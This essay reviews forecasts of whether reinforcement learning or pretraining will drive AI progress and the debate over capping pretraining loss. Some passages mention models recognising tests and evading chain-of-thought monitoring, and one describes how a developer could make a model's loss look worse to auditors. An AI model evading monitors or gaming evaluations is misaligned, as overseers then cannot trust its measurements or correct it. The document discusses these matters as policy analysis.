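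The forecast date depends heavily on how much compute R1's RL used. Epoch AI put it at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs at just over 10²⁶, a gap of about 170 times. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold a year. Allowing for growth in the largest runs, the gap would shrink by a factor of 250 a year and close in 11 months. But R1's RL probably used closer to 10²² FLOP, which makes the gap about 10,000 times. Closing it would take 20 months, until January 2027. OpenAI may have been further along than DeepSeek, so the original date could still have been right even if the R1 estimate was too high.

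xAI announced RL "at pretraining scale" only two months after the forecast, and the industry estimates that Lambert presents put RL and other post-training far ahead of pretraining by late 2026. RL has therefore very likely caught up in the companies' overall use of compute. Nobody has published the figures needed to check individual frontier models, or to tell whether RL compute has since grown fourfold a year.

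Epoch AI also warned that reasoning models might improve more slowly after RL caught up. Suitable problems could run out, skills might not carry over from math and programming to less well-defined work, and the cost of finding good training methods might stay high. But it said progress could stay fast if better data and algorithms had driven most of it. OpenAI's capability gains did slow after o3, but that also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI could add long reasoning only once. Across the industry, the best models kept improving quickly.

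Nesov's forecast used METR's time horizon, which had begun growing faster. Nesov thought the likely cause was RL compute rapidly catching up with pretraining. If that boost ended soon, models would be less than a year ahead of the older trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

METR's time horizons allow a rough check. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025. At the older pace, reaching a 40-hour work week would take 4.3 more doublings, or about 30 months. METR reported a horizon of about that length in November 2026, after 15 months, so models had gained another 15 months on the older trend. If METR's estimates of human working time are too high and the true horizon is 17 hours, the gain is about seven months, which is consistent with Nesov's forecast. RL did not produce all of the gain, since pretraining also improved quickly in 2026.

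Capability scores give another reason to doubt a one-time gain. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, argued in November 2026 that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and that each company then kept up its new pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If RL caused these changes, it raised the yearly pace of progress, whereas Nesov expected a single push and then a return to the old pace. But the timing is only a correlation, and nostalgebraist's data for individual companies are sparse.

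Ord's forecast was the most pessimistic about RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord concluded from the low slope of OpenAI's training curves that companies might get one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 by increasing RL tenfold, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Ord also thought that pretraining had stalled, which left longer reasoning as the only way to turn more compute into capability.

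Cotra and Denain found a sharp fall in OpenAI's loss. Unless that fall is an artifact, as Ord suspects, the assumption about pretraining was wrong. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's disclosure as the first evidence from a closed lab that pretraining is not plateauing.

Ord's narrower claim, that adding compute alone has become a poor way to improve models, could still be right if companies lowered their losses mainly through better algorithms, as Kaplan's account suggests. Nobody has published a frontier training curve that covers the next tenfold increase in RL, so that part of the forecast remains open.

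Ord's emphasis on inference has some new support. OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, but two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, did not. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that the measures diverged because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

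The hypothesis would make sense if benchmark scores depend on both how well a model predicts each token and how much it gains from writing more. A better base model could improve the first without improving the second, and its score would then rise less than the improvement in its loss suggests. In that case, Ord was right that long outputs contribute much of a model's capability, but he underestimated what pretraining could still add. Longer outputs also don't help a model that can't use the extra tokens, as with GPT-4o, which leveled off at tasks of about ten minutes in METR's tests however much it wrote.

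### Forecasts that RL would take the lead

Silver and Sutton expected data from agents' own experience to eventually dwarf human data. They had in mind agents that learn continuously over long periods, get rewards from measurable effects in the world and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Developers' spending has moved in this direction, and long reasoning traces from other models make up most of the data in some recent training mixtures. But most RL still takes place in environments that people or companies build for it. The forecast has no date or threshold, so no single year's results can refute it.

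The suggestion by Patel and AJ that RL "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI" has the same problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but researchers disagree about what would count. The word "could" also makes the claim compatible with almost any outcome. Their report contains several more specific expectations, which have done reasonably well:

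- They expected developers to keep applying RL to models after release, and Anthropic to update its models more often. Anthropic's step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, with almost the same pretraining loss, fits this.
- They expected labs to run RL across hundreds of specialized domains. Anthropic now uses thousands of environments, though it has not said how many domains they cover.
- They expected the length of tasks that models can handle to grow faster outside coding than within it. There is no comparable measure for most other work, but the evidence from open-ended research points the other way.

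Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization, say it is unclear to what extent further post-training depends on better base models. But they find it plausible that a lab could get to a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently" from existing base models. They think that system could then most likely build even smarter AI, including by methods that don't require a lower pretraining loss.

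OpenAI's progress from o3 to GPT-5.2 at a nearly constant loss is the best evidence for this view. The small-scale experiments are less favorable. In chess, models with worse pretraining improved more slowly during RL and levelled off at a lower skill level. Research also requires judgment about which questions are worth pursuing, and developers have no program that can score that judgment. The cleanest test would be to freeze a base model and spend two or three years improving it only through post-training. A competitive lab has no reason to do that, so the forecast may never get a fair test unless developers agree to stop improving pretraining.

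In a September 2026 discussion on his podcast, Patel asked three model developers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence would not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge named a persistent gap between training environments and the real world, but thought it unlikely. John Schulman said that new models repeatedly amaze people and then start to feel dumb after a month or so of use. He found it hard to predict how many more times that would happen.

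Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, asked how far the current recipe is from the best learning system that could run on a chip. That recipe is RL applied to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Many people expect instead that once an AI is even slightly better than every human at AI research, running hundreds of thousands of copies will overcome any remaining obstacle. These answers describe conditions under which progress might stall, but none of the three was predicting that it would. They aren't forecasts of RL's share, but they show that such a forecast has to assume that RL generalizes beyond its environments and that weak judgment doesn't cancel out gains elsewhere.

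### The forecast that better prediction will lead

Pachocki made the most precise forecast about pretraining. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity enters the range from about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He reasons that surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at compressing text.

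OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The date at which a model enters the window depends on which past rate continues:

| Yearly fall in loss | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.04 (average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | May 2028 | April 2029 |

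If OpenAI keeps publishing its losses on the same text, anyone will be able to see when a model reaches the window. The rest of the forecast will be much harder to score, because Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. Almost any impressive result from a model in the window could seem to confirm the forecast. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, similarly remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

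A useful test would require Pachocki to list the expected capabilities in advance. It would also have to separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of RL, for example by giving an older base model the same post-training.

Pachocki also thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to these discoveries. The forecast is only that this could "conceivably" happen, so a 2027 without such advances would not prove it wrong. But it does imply that Pachocki thinks the large gains are likely to come from pretraining, and loss falling much faster than in 2026 would support that view.

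### The dispute over limits based on loss

These forecasts affect how governments and companies might slow AI development. Earlier rules relied on training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that this was reasonable when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Those rules often miss later sources of capability, such as distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning.

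Pachocki proposes instead that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross the first one until they have reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects that practice to work less well as loss falls, and expects models to become better at recognizing tests. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because more efficient use of compute seems to drive much of the acceleration in AI research.

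Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). One problem is that loss doesn't reflect improvements from RL. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to train a model with a loss below 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's main worry is that if a limit on loss kept developers from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed RL environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would hold back pretraining, in which models mostly learn to imitate, while developers expanded RL, which selects plans for their results. More RL need not produce worse behavior if developers improve their scoring as they go, but the limit would give them a reason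 to add environments faster than they can check them.

How serious this problem is depends on which forecast is right. If the base model soon limits what RL can add, a cap on loss would eventually limit overall capability. If Larsen and colleagues are right about existing base models, a lab could comply with the cap and still build a superhuman AI researcher. They favor the proposal anyway. In the simple version they analyze, developers would train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They argue that a limit that misses post-training is incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could add other limits once a first standard exists.

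Developers could also make a model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on that text is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a developer could use a subtler method. Suppose a model reserves 10% of its probability at every position for a token that never appears in the test. The probability of every real token then falls by 10%, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. This would raise a loss of 0.732 to 0.837, and the developer could remove the handicap after the test by blocking the unused token. To prevent this, auditors would need to be able to inspect the training method and try to bring out hidden abilities.

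Even if developers are honest, their losses need a common unit to be comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprisal of 180 in natural-log units. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 400, their losses per token are 0.72 and 0.45, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set.

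A harder problem is that research would continue under the cap. Developers could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then apply them all at once when the limit ended or somebody broke it. Others could also steal the unused methods. If gw is right that OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026 because two years of delayed research took effect together, the catch-up after a cap could be similarly abrupt. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit progress in pretraining algorithms as well. They still think a temporary cap is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterward outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

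Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers could combine these measures with a waiting period that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed, during which a lab would not use a new frontier model to help build a stronger one. Unlike a cap on loss, the waiting period would apply regardless of how the lab had made the model more capable.
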